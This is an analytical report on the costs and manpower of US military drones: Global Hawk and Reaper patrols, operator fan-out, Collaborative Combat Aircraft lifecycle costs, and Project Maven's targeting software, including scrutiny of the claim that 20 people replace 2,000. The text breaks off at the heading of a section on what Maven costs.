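The best public cost comparison is the Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, which covers three drones and six crewed surveillance aircraft. It compares the Global Hawk in detail with the P-8, the US Navy's crewed patrol aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) reproduces the main figures.

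| | Global Hawk | P-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 |
| Running cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Lifecycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |
| Aircraft destroyed per million flying hours | 23 | none at the time |

The Global Hawk drone is cheaper to buy and 38 per cent cheaper to run, but only 17 per cent cheaper over its life. The lifetime saving is smaller because each drone will fly fewer hours before it crashes or retires.

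Subtracting running cost from lifecycle cost leaves a purchase cost of about $16,500 per flying hour for the Global Hawk drone and $12,400 for the P-8. Dividing each aircraft's total purchase cost by its hourly figure gives a life of about 14,500 flying hours for the Global Hawk and 24,800 for the P-8. The Global Hawk flies more hours each year but lasts about 15 years, compared with about 42 for the P-8, so it flies fewer hours in total.

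Losses are one cause. The Air Force lost 23 Global Hawks in a million hours. Replacing them would cost about $5.5 billion, or $5,500 per hour. That somewhat overstates the damage, because an old aircraft is worth less than its replacement, and the lifecycle figure already allows for losses.

The P-8's cost per flight hour could be lower than these figures suggest, because it has recently flown more than the 589 hours a year in the Navy's projection, which would spread its purchase cost over more hours. It could also be higher, because the P-8 is a young aircraft and Acquisition Talk notes that its running costs may rise with age. The comparison also leaves out what each aircraft achieves in an hour. A P-8 can carry more equipment, while a Global Hawk puts no crew in danger.

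The Reaper itself is much cheaper to run, at roughly $5,000 or less per flying hour. At $5,000 an hour, a year of continuous flying costs about $44 million. But the RC-26, a small crewed propeller aircraft, falls in the same hourly range, so much of the Reaper's low running cost probably comes from being small and slow, and only part from having no crew aboard.

These comparisons also rest mostly on years when few enemies could shoot at American drones. Task & Purpose put the cost of Reapers lost in recent combat at $300 million to almost $600 million. That range reflects price estimates of about $16 million to $28 million per Reaper, which implies that the Air Force lost about 20. defence-industry.eu reports that losses over Iran in 2026 have made officials doubt whether the Reaper can survive even moderately capable air defences, and it puts the price of a Reaper with advanced sensors at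 up to $50 million.

Nobody was aboard those aircraft. When a Reaper goes down, the air force loses the drone, but all 170 people on the patrol can still work the next day. Losing a crewed aircraft can also mean having to replace a pilot whose training took years.

### How many drones one operator can fly

A Reaper crew flies one drone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out a way to calculate how many robots a person could handle instead. Their method needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Together they give the fan-out:

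$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{interaction time} + \text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} = 1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

If a drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, its operator can use those nine minutes to tend three more like it, so the fan-out is four. A drone that needs constant steering, as a Reaper does when landing or attacking, has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out of one.

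Under the formula, a force can save operators by building drones that can be left alone for longer or by making each intervention shorter. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the first approach can backfire. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. A more capable robot may need such elaborate instructions that the extra interaction time cancels the gain. They also count reprogramming as interaction, so by their standard a drone that flies alone for a day after engineers have spent a week adjusting its software has saved very little human time.

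Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. An operator who doesn't trust a robot will check it long before it needs help, so neglect time in practice depends partly on the operator.

Interaction time is hard to measure because nobody can see when an operator starts thinking about a particular drone. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured the fan-out and how long each robot stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort. The result is useful for comparing two control screens, but it isn't evidence that the equation is right, because it was calculated from that equation.

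The simple formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice, drones have to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of course slides, lists three kinds of delay. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, while the operator works out the problem and carries out a solution, or because the operator hasn't yet grasped that the situation has changed.

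A simple way to include waiting is to add it to the interaction time. If each drone in the example waits three minutes, the sum becomes:

$$1 + \frac{9}{3 + 3} = 2.5$$

The same operator with the same drones can now handle two or three of them instead of four.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used a simulation of several drones to measure the effect of the waiting times. Including them cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even when the software was highly automated and people managed only the exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent, so an operator expected to handle ten drones could handle only about six.

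That second result matters for putting people on the loop, because a person still needs time to notice that something has gone wrong even when the drones no longer wait for approval. More recent work also finds that the older formulas overestimate how many robots one operator can handle. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that they confuse what a robot can do with how its operator behaves.

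Even a high fan-out would save fewer people on Reaper patrols than the formula implies, because it affects only the crews. Four patrols take 680 people, of whom 80 are pilots and sensor operators. If one crew could run four drones, the Air Force would need 20 crew members instead of 80, which would cut the total by 9 per cent. A fan-out of 2.5 would cut it by 7 per cent. The other 600 people would still have to repair the aircraft, maintain the links and watch the video.

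Those savings also depend on the patrols staying quiet. If two of the four drones had to support troops under fire at the same time, the Air Force would need a spare crew.

### Landing without a pilot

The US Army has already automated part of the flying. Its operators use a mouse to tell a drone where to go, and the drone takes off and lands by itself. The head of the Army's training command told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2016 that Army operators have no stick or rudder and don't go through pilot training. They take an eight-week basic course and the written part of the civilian pilot's exam. Most are sergeants and other enlisted soldiers, whereas the Air Force used officers to fly its Reapers.

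Automatic landing therefore changed who could do the job and made operators cheaper to train and employ. The Army's drone force still grew, from fewer than 200 soldiers in September 2001 to more than 7,000 by 2016. Over the same period the Army acquired more than 700 medium and large drones and 6,500 small ones.

Automated landing did not remove the need for training, because operators still have to learn how to find targets and work with troops on the ground. In fiscal 2014, operators in 61 of the 65 non-deployed units with the Shadow, a small Army drone, flew an average of 150 hours in training, about 200 fewer than the minimum.

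The Air Force has more to gain from automatic landing, because it keeps separate crews abroad for take-off and landing. If a Reaper can land itself, the satellite delay matters much less and the mission crew in the United States can supervise the whole flight. The Air Force can then cut the launch crews' posts abroad and the relief crews who rotate into them. Most of the airfield's staff would stay, because mechanics still have to meet the drone on the runway, refuel it and load its weapons.

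### Five hundred successors

The Air Force now plans to replace the Reaper with a cheaper drone, the Massed Modular Aircraft. In September 2026 the Air Force's civilian head, Troy Meink, said it would field 500 by 2032, with the first 100 by 2029, alongside 500 drone wingmen for its fighters. MeriTalk reports that the new aircraft could carry out surveillance and attacks, jam enemy electronics or relay communications, depending on its equipment. The Air Force is still refining the concept. Meink described the aircraft as highly autonomous and promised more combat power and better prices, but MeriTalk's account of his speech gives no target for the number of people needed per aircraft.

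The number of people the new drones need depends on how the Air Force uses them. They would need few operators in peacetime if they stayed in storage until a war, but could need many more if they took over the Reaper's daily patrols. If four of the new aircraft were enough for one patrol, 500 could support 125 patrols, which would take 21,250 people at 170 per patrol. To run those patrols with the 10,200 people that 60 Reaper patrols require, the Air Force would have to cut each patrol to about 82 people. Removing every pilot and sensor operator would only cut it to 150.

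## Drone wingmen for fighter pilots: purchase price and lifecycle cost

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a jet-powered drone that flies with a crewed fighter and takes orders from its pilot. A Reaper drone needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground whenever it flies, but the pilot directing a CCA would be flying anyway. The US Air Force could therefore add aircraft without adding operators. It would still have to pay people to maintain the drones and update their software, and those costs have drawn much less attention than the purchase price.

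The Air Force wants CCAs because it expects Chinese forces to outnumber its fighters in a war over Taiwan. Its fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Officials estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. The drones could fly ahead to look for enemy aircraft, fire missiles or jam radars. An enemy who couldn't tell them from fighters might also waste missiles on them. Australia, China and Russia are developing similar aircraft.

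### What the pilot decides on one mission

The Air Force keeps its tactics secret, but it has described the drones' tasks in enough detail to sketch a mission. Suppose an F-22 pilot has two CCAs and must stop enemy fighters from reaching a tanker aircraft.

Before take-off, planners load the route, the area the drones may enter and instructions in case the radio link is lost. The drones take off from a runway and join the F-22. The pilot then orders them to fly ahead and watch a group of enemy aircraft. *Ready Player None?* (Sharp, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a research institute in Washington, describes such an order. The drones hold set positions relative to an enemy aircraft, so each has to adjust whenever the enemy or the other drone moves. They coordinate with each other without needing the pilot's input on every turn.

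The drones send back what their sensors detect. The pilot decides which aircraft are hostile and orders a drone to attack one of them. The drone's software chooses the approach, works out when the target is in range and releases the missile. The pilot is in the loop for the attack but only supervises the flying ("on the loop").

The Air Force calls its collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) semi-autonomous. If a pilot could tell a drone to defend an area and let it pick its own targets, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. The same aircraft could fall into either category, depending on its software and orders.

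Approving an attack also gives the pilot less control than it may seem to. A pilot 100 kilometres from the target can't see it and has to rely on data collected by the drone and sorted by its software. If the software has labelled an airliner as a bomber, the pilot may have nothing else to check the label against, and automation bias makes the pilot less likely to question it.

If the enemy shoots the pilot down, somebody else must take control of the CCAs. Air Force officials have said that crews in bombers, tankers and radar aircraft might also control them, as might people at ground stations. Staffing one ground seat around the clock takes 4.9 people, so a ground backup would bring back some of the operators the CCAs were meant to do without.

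### Why the Air Force buys the software separately

A CCA needs flight software to keep it stable and mission autonomy to decide how it carries out its task. Flight software depends on the aircraft's shape and weight, so the manufacturer supplies it. Mission autonomy is more general, so software that can divide a search area between two drones could do the same on another model.

The Air Force therefore buys mission autonomy under separate contracts. In June 2026 it chose six companies that can compete to supply the software for six years, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also won orders for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can buy licences from any of the six.

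A common standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) separates the mission software from the aircraft, so the same software can work in different aircraft. In simplified form, the mission software sends an instruction such as "fly to this point at this height", and the flight software turns it into movements of the engine and control surfaces. The flight software reports the aircraft's position and fuel in return. Because the government owns the standard, a manufacturer can't use a private one to shut out its rivals.

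A flight in October 2026 probably showed that a fighter pilot can direct a drone wingman in the air. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an F-22 had controlled Anduril's prototype in flight. Shield AI said that its Hivemind software had recently carried out orders from an airborne F-22 pilot, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. If both accounts describe the same flight, Shield AI's software was flying an aircraft built by Anduril, a competitor.

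Each combination of aircraft and software needs testing even with a common standard, because software that works on one aircraft may command another to turn more tightly than it can. Two aircraft and six software suppliers make 12 combinations. If every supplier issued an update each month, that would mean 144 tests a year. The Air Force can avoid most of this work by using only one or two suppliers at a time, but it would lose some of the competition it wanted.

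The payment terms are also unusual, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, as judged by their feedback and its performance in combat. This gives suppliers a reason to fix what pilots complain about. In peacetime, though, the Air Force has to judge performance from exercises, so a supplier may earn the full fee for software that would do badly against a real enemy.

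### From an AI-flown F-16 to a missile shot

The mission software builds on earlier experiments, including Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In August 2020, software written by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The software had exact information about its opponent's position, which it would not have in a real fight.

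In December 2022, ACE researchers began testing such software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. By September 2023 they had flown the aircraft in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. Over 21 flights the researchers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

ACE showed that software could fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres close to another aircraft. It saved no manpower, because the test aircraft carried safety pilots and engineers reworked the software between flights. A CCA, by contrast, has to work with other aircraft and fight enemies too far away to see, so coordination matters more than sharp turns.

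The Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril in 2024 to build CCA prototypes. The General Atomics YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A two months later. (The Y marks a prototype; the production models are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A.)

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, injuring nobody. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses both values to calculate how strongly to move the controls. The company's president said the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The stated cause was therefore in the software that keeps the drone flying, not in the mission autonomy that has attracted most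 of the interest. The company changed the software and resumed flights. This is the manufacturer's account, and an Air Force investigation might add to it.

The tests became harder in the second half of 2026:

| 2026 | Test |
|---|---|
| July | An Air Force experimental unit operated a YFQ-44A during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada |
| By mid-September | Anduril's drone fired an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a simulated target |
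| September | The General Atomics drone flew alongside crewed fighters |
| October | An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight |
| 26 October | Several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against distant aircraft |
| By 1 December | A YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target |

Some of these tests showed less than their descriptions suggest. Trials of actual teamwork were still to come when *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described the September flights. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported on the October formation, but Shield AI, whose software controlled it, did not say how many aircraft took part. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) explained that the target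 in the latest missile test existed only as data. A digital target is a sensible way to test the launch, but it gives little idea of how the drone would cope with an enemy who hides, jams its radar and shoots back.

The Air Force was also preparing to test the drones in a larger exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*. An exercise like this can show whether a pilot has time to command drones while handling all the other tasks of combat.

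### The plan for 500 aircraft

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both models in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. At the time, it expected to buy more than 150 combat-ready CCAs by the end of the decade. In September, Troy Meink set a goal of 500 in service by 2032, and the Air Force eventually wants about 1,000. Anduril says it aims to build 150 a year, so factory capacity may not be the main limit.

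For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested about $2.52 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs): $996.5 million to buy them, $150 million for advance purchases towards the following year's aircraft, and about $1.37 billion for research and development. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) gives a total of $2.37 billion, which leaves out the advance purchases. At $20 million per aircraft, the $996.5 million would buy at most 49, and fewer if part of it went on spare parts and support equipment.

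Congress had not approved the request by mid-September. It had passed a stopgap law that kept federal spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, MeriTalk reported. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force had asked for only $15 million to buy CCAs, so another year at that level would barely start production. Meink complained that stopgap funding discourages companies from investing in the factories that would bring the price down.

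### How a $9 million aircraft comes to cost $35 million

In 2023 the Air Force's price target was $20 million to $40 million per aircraft, and the service later lowered the upper end to $30 million. Industry experts told Sharp that the Air Force had since begun aiming for $10 million or less per aircraft in the first batch. By September 2026 the estimate was $20 million for the air vehicle alone, excluding sensors and other mission equipment, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*.

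*CCA Sticker Shock* (Sharp, 2025) estimates that a fleet of 1,000 drone wingmen would have a lifecycle cost from 2024 to 2045 of $35 billion to $55 billion if each aircraft costs $9 million to buy, and $80 billion to $125 billion if each costs $37 million. Even the cheapest aircraft would therefore cost $35 million to $55 million over its life.

His method is simple enough to reconstruct. He added research to purchase and assumed that the sum would be either 60 or 40 per cent of the lifecycle cost, with operation and support making up the rest. His published totals imply about $12 billion for research. For the $9 million aircraft with low support costs, the calculation is:

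$$\frac{\$12\text{ billion} + 1{,}000 \times \$9\text{ million}}{0.6} = \$35\text{ billion}$$

The two middle rows below show approximate totals, calculated with the same formula, for the Air Force's current estimate of $20 million and its old ceiling of $30 million. Sharp did not publish these totals.

| Price per aircraft | Purchase of 1,000 | Total with low support costs | Total with high support costs | Purchase as share of total |
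|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $9 billion | $35 billion | $55 billion | 16–26% |
| $20 million | $20 billion | about $53 billion | about $80 billion | 25–38% |
| $30 million | $30 billion | about $70 billion | about $105 billion | 29–43% |
| $37 million | $37 billion | $80 billion | $125 billion | 30–46% |

In every row, the purchase price accounts for less than half of the bill.

Operation and support is the least certain part of the lifecycle cost. The Air Force had not published an estimate, so in January 2025 CSBA gave a questionnaire to 38 people from the Pentagon, industry and research institutes. The most common answer put research and purchase at 60 per cent of the lifecycle cost, but many respondents expected a lower share. Most thought the aircraft would last either six to ten years or 11 to 20, and Sharp used ten. These are informed guesses by a small group, made when nobody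 had operated a CCA fleet.

Sharp's method also ties support costs to the purchase price, although the two need not rise together. Under this method, the $9 million aircraft costs $1.4 million to $3.3 million a year to support, and the $37 million aircraft costs $3.2 million to $7.5 million. A more expensive aircraft may well need more costly parts, but mechanics' salaries don't rise in proportion to its price.

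If a support worker costs an illustrative $150,000 a year, the cheapest scenario's yearly $1.4 million per aircraft pays for nine people and leaves almost nothing for fuel, parts or software licences. That scenario is possible only if a CCA needs very few people. If operation and support took 70 per cent of lifecycle cost, as GAO says it historically has for weapon systems, a fleet of aircraft priced at $20 million each would cost about $107 billion over its life instead of $53 billion to $80 billion.

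The lifecycle cost per aircraft depends on fleet size because research costs roughly the same however many aircraft the Air Force buys. If the Air Force stopped at 500 aircraft costing $20 million each, and support costs were low, the fleet's lifecycle cost would fall from $53 billion to about $37 billion, but the lifecycle cost per aircraft would rise from $53 million to $73 million.

Sharp assumed no losses in training or combat, which keeps his estimate low. If the Air Force lost 2 per cent of its 1,000 drones each year, replacing them at $20 million each would cost $400 million a year. His assumptions about research spending have held up so far. The Air Force's earlier plan implied about $2.8 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2027, and the amounts since provided or requested come to about $2.9 billion.

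Even the most expensive of these fleets would cost 9 per cent as much as the Pentagon's entire F-35 programme, and CCAs would take less than 5 per cent of Air Force spending over ten years. Sharp supports the CCA programme but worries that members of Congress who have heard only the purchase price will feel misled when they learn the full cost, and may cut the programme as punishment.

A short service life also reduces the drone's cost advantage. Sharp priced the F-35A at $110 million, which is about $3.7 million per year if the fighter lasts 30 years. A $20 million drone that lasts ten years costs $2 million per year. The drone's purchase price is therefore 18 per cent of the fighter's, but its purchase cost per year of service is 55 per cent. That yearly cost would fall if drones that spend most of peacetime on the ground lasted longer than ten years.

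### Two drones per pilot, or five

The Air Force arrived at the figure of 1,000 CCAs by assuming two drones for each of 200 next-generation crewed fighters and 300 F-35s. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had earlier suggested that one crewed aircraft might control up to five drones, which would allow a fleet of 2,500.

Pilots' opinions of the technology have improved. Early in the programme, one pilot said it was not much further along than PowerPoint as something to take to war. An industry expert told Sharp that pilots in later demonstrations found simulated CCAs quick to learn and easier to control than they had expected. A simulator can show that five drones are manageable on a screen, but it may leave out fatigue, jamming and the fear of being shot at.

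The fan-out formula used for the Reaper assumes that the operator has no other task, but a fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft. If the pilot can spare 12 minutes an hour and each drone needs four minutes of attention in that time, the pilot can control at most three drones, and none while evading a missile.

Drones that coordinate among themselves could raise the limit on how many a pilot can control. If the pilot gives one order to the whole group, five drones take little more of the pilot's time than two. Steven Fino, a former fighter pilot who has studied military automation, told Sharp that this ability would be the "game changer". Coordination helps less with attacks, because five drones may find five targets and the pilot has to approve an attack on each. A force that wants the pilot to control more drones may have to let the pilot approve several attacks at once, with less scrutiny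 of each.

Assigning more drones to each operator would reduce the number of Reaper crews, but with CCAs it could increase the Air Force's total manpower. CCAs have no crews to cut, so moving from two per fighter to five saves no operators and adds three aircraft that somebody must refuel, arm and repair.

The Air Force would need fewer people if it used the higher ratio of drones to fighters to buy fewer fighters. At five drones per fighter, 1,000 CCAs would need 200 fighters, compared with 500 at two per fighter. With 300 fewer fighters and about 1.5 pilots per aircraft, the Air Force would need 450 fewer pilots, and fewer mechanics too. The Air Force does not plan to do this. It told Congress in 2025 that CCAs enhance crewed aircraft and do not replace them.

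### Mechanics, squadrons and flying hours

The most promising saving on the ground comes from flying less. Fighter pilots must fly regularly to stay skilled, which uses fuel and wears out aircraft. A drone has no pilot to keep in practice, and Air Force officials say people could train with CCAs mostly in simulators. The simulator can run the same mission software as the aircraft, so the simulated drone could behave much like the real one.

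Flying drones less in peacetime doesn't reduce the need for mechanics proportionally, because the Air Force must have enough of them for a war. Suppose a unit's drones make four flights a day in peacetime and 48 in war, and each mechanic can prepare two flights a day. The unit needs two mechanics in peacetime and 24 when war starts. If all 24 must be ready at once, the Air Force has to pay them through years of standby. It could use part-time reservists instead. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked how the National Guard and Reserve would fit into CCA operations.

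The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is testing ways to use and support the drones. The Air Force has also named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for a unit that would keep CCAs ready for rapid deployment. Neither step settles how many people a permanent fleet needs. Sharp's 2025 list of unanswered questions includes whether CCAs will belong to fighter squadrons or to squadrons of their own, whether they will share mechanics with crewed aircraft, and whether the Air Force will have to increase its end strength to support them.

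Putting drones in fighter squadrons looks cheaper than giving them their own, because the same mechanics could service both at different times of day. But the drones are meant to fly with the fighters, so shared crews would have to fuel and arm both at once. Separate squadrons avoid that problem, but the air force has to pay for additional commanders, offices and stores.

The Air Force also wants to spread its aircraft over many airfields so that China can't destroy them all at once. In one of Sharp's models, 500 CCAs operate against Chinese forces near Taiwan from 14 bases, with no more than 36 at each. If every base needs at least 50 people for fuel, weapons and communications, 14 bases need at least 700 people, compared with 200 for four large bases. Dispersal may well be worth the extra people in war, but it makes the promised small support force harder to achieve.

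The AQM-34 Lightning Bug, a drone the Air Force used to photograph enemy territory during the Vietnam War, shows how support work can grow. The drones first landed by parachute, but hard landings damaged too many, so helicopters began catching them in mid-air. This worked 96.7 per cent of the time, but by one estimate it made up half of the drone's operating cost. By another estimate, moving 36 Lightning Bugs took nearly as much transport capacity as moving 72 F-4 fighters. CCAs use runways, so they don't need recovery helicopters, but they must compete with crewed aircraft for space.

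### Cheaper than fighters, but an addition to the payroll

The argument that CCAs save money rests on comparing them with the crewed fighters that the Air Force would otherwise need. At Sharp's price, 1,000 F-35As would cost $110 billion to buy, against $20 billion for 1,000 CCAs at the current estimate. The fighters would also need about 1,500 pilots, who would cost roughly $4.5 billion over ten years, at almost $1.5 million each for basic training and $150,000 a year in pay. Needing fewer pilots therefore accounts for only a small part of the saving. The Air Force also loses no pilot when an enemy shoots down a drone, but a peacetime budget doesn't include that benefit.

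This comparison is too favorable to the drone, because a CCA can't do everything an F-35 can. It also assumes that the Air Force would otherwise have bought 1,000 more fighters, which it had no plan or money to do. CCAs add a new fleet to today's force without retiring an old one. If each needed ten support staff, 1,000 would need 10,000 people, about as many as 60 Reaper patrols need.

Sharp expects costs to exceed the early estimates in software and logistics. The Air Force wants to use the same mission autonomy in other programmes, so accountants could charge much of its cost to those programmes, making the CCA look cheaper without saving any money. Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would be valuable in a war, but somebody has to write and test each update, and doing so in one night is risky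 because autonomous systems are hard to verify.

A lower purchase price can increase manpower because the same budget buys more drones. Sharp notes that $13 billion could buy 200 tougher drones at $65 million each, to stay near Taiwan, or 1,300 cheaper ones at $10 million each, for quick attacks farther away. If every drone needed ten support staff, the tougher fleet would need 2,000 people and the cheaper one 13,000. At $150,000 a year each, the extra 11,000 people would cost $16.5 billion over ten years, more than the drones themselves. Tougher drones might need more maintenance, but even with 30 people each they would need 6,000, less than half the cheaper fleet's total.

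## Intelligence and targeting software: Project Maven and the claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000

About a third of the people behind a Reaper patrol process the data it sends back, and their work doesn't shrink when one crew flies more drones. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to give them software that finds people and vehicles in video. The programme has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which American officers use to pick targets and assign weapons to them. Its supporters say it lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. That is by far the largest manpower saving claimed for autonomy, and the evidence for it is thin.

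### More pictures than analysts

Air Force intelligence centres processed 381,000 hours of drone video in fiscal 2015, two years before Maven began. Nobody has published how much footage they left unwatched. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports only that cameras consistently outnumbered trained analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

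Satellites make the problem worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts. Most of the images show nothing of military interest, but a person or software still has to check them.

Watching is only part of an analyst's job. Watching each of those 381,000 hours once would have taken about 213 people. At the earlier rough estimate of 57 analysts per patrol, 60 patrols needed about 3,400. Several people working on the same video may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably other work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent getting it together. His figures are surely rough, but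 they suggest that software that only watches video would save less work than one might hope.

Project Maven began with surveillance. It used computer vision, software that learns to recognise objects from pictures people have already labelled. By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images by hand, according to the reference article *Project Maven*. Google was the first main contractor, but it let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, which sells software for combining data, replaced it.

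### From a yellow box to a missile

Suppose a satellite photographs a lorry carrying a missile launcher. Maven's computer vision draws a yellow box around the lorry and labels it. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

The analyst's check matters because the software makes many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may do better. Checking the boxes, however, can correct only false alarms. If the software misses a second lorry, no box appears, and an analyst who looks only at boxes will miss it too.

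Next, Maven puts the lorry on a map with other information, such as radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. They still have to judge whether a radio signal came from the lorry or from a farmhouse beside it.

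If the analysts think the lorry is a launcher, they nominate it as a target. People then have to decide whether an attack would be lawful and how urgent it is. Since 2024 officers have also been able to question the system in ordinary English through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets, while The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

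Maven passes the nomination up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. The software also lists the aircraft and guns that could hit the lorry, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. A person picks one and orders the attack. Afterwards, analysts examine new images to see what the attack hit.

Because a person is in the loop at every strike, Maven isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. Much of its work is moving data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people transferring detections between them by hand. A senior officer told C4ISRNET that passing a target through the process now takes less than a minute.

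Software can detect an object correctly, and people can still misjudge what it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. The detection did not establish whether the people inside were enemies, and the ground commander had very little time to decide before calling in an attack. A survivor said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

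### Where the 20 and the 2,000 come from

The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 rests on one paragraph by Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She examined how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for units that deploy at short notice, helped to develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's targeting cell chooses targets and passes them to whoever will fire. Probasco wrote that it could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, a cell many regard as the most efficient in American history. The new cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the old one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

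She gives no data or source for either number and doesn't say whether the two cells matched in number of targets, speed or accuracy. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She studied how the Army and its suppliers built the software and deliberately left out the details of its use. She most likely heard the comparison from people close to the programme, and it may well be right, but it is not a measurement.

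The wording also suggests that the two numbers cover different groups. The 20 people were in the cell itself, while the 2,000 are people whose work benefited the old cell, which could include analysts and planners elsewhere. A fair comparison would also count everybody whose work the new cell used. At least 21 software companies helped develop Maven, and interviewees put the figure as high as 70. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises and went abroad with them. One contractor did only testing. The 20 do not include any of these people or those who labelled the images.

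If each of 21 companies had ten people on the project, counting them would raise the new cell's total from 20 to 230, which is about a ninth of the old cell's 2,000 instead of a hundredth. With 70 companies, the total would be 720, more than a third. These totals are too high because the same engineers serve every unit that uses Maven, so only a share of them should count toward each unit, but the right number is clearly larger than 20.

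An exercise is also less demanding than a war, because the corps practised for a limited time and against targets that posed no threat. Twenty people can fill only four positions around the clock for a year. If the cell needs 20 people on duty at once, a long war would require about 98.

If Cukor's figures are right and analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, software that did all the gathering would let each analyst do the work of 33. Twenty people could then do the work of about 670, a third of the 2,000 claimed. The rest would have to come from faster analysis, other improvements since 2003, or the difference in what the two numbers measure.

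Others who repeat the claim tend to omit these doubts. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes of "only 20 soldiers instead of 2,000", although Probasco wrote of people and staff members. CSIS quotes her accurately and calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

Neither Probasco nor the leaders of an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division report that the Army abolished any posts. The battalion's leaders told DefenseScoop that tools they had built in Maven, which they use to pull together records of people, equipment and property, reduce staff work. They value the tools because the division has to be able to deploy within 18 hours, but leaving sooner with the same staff doesn't reduce a battalion's payroll.

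### What Maven costs

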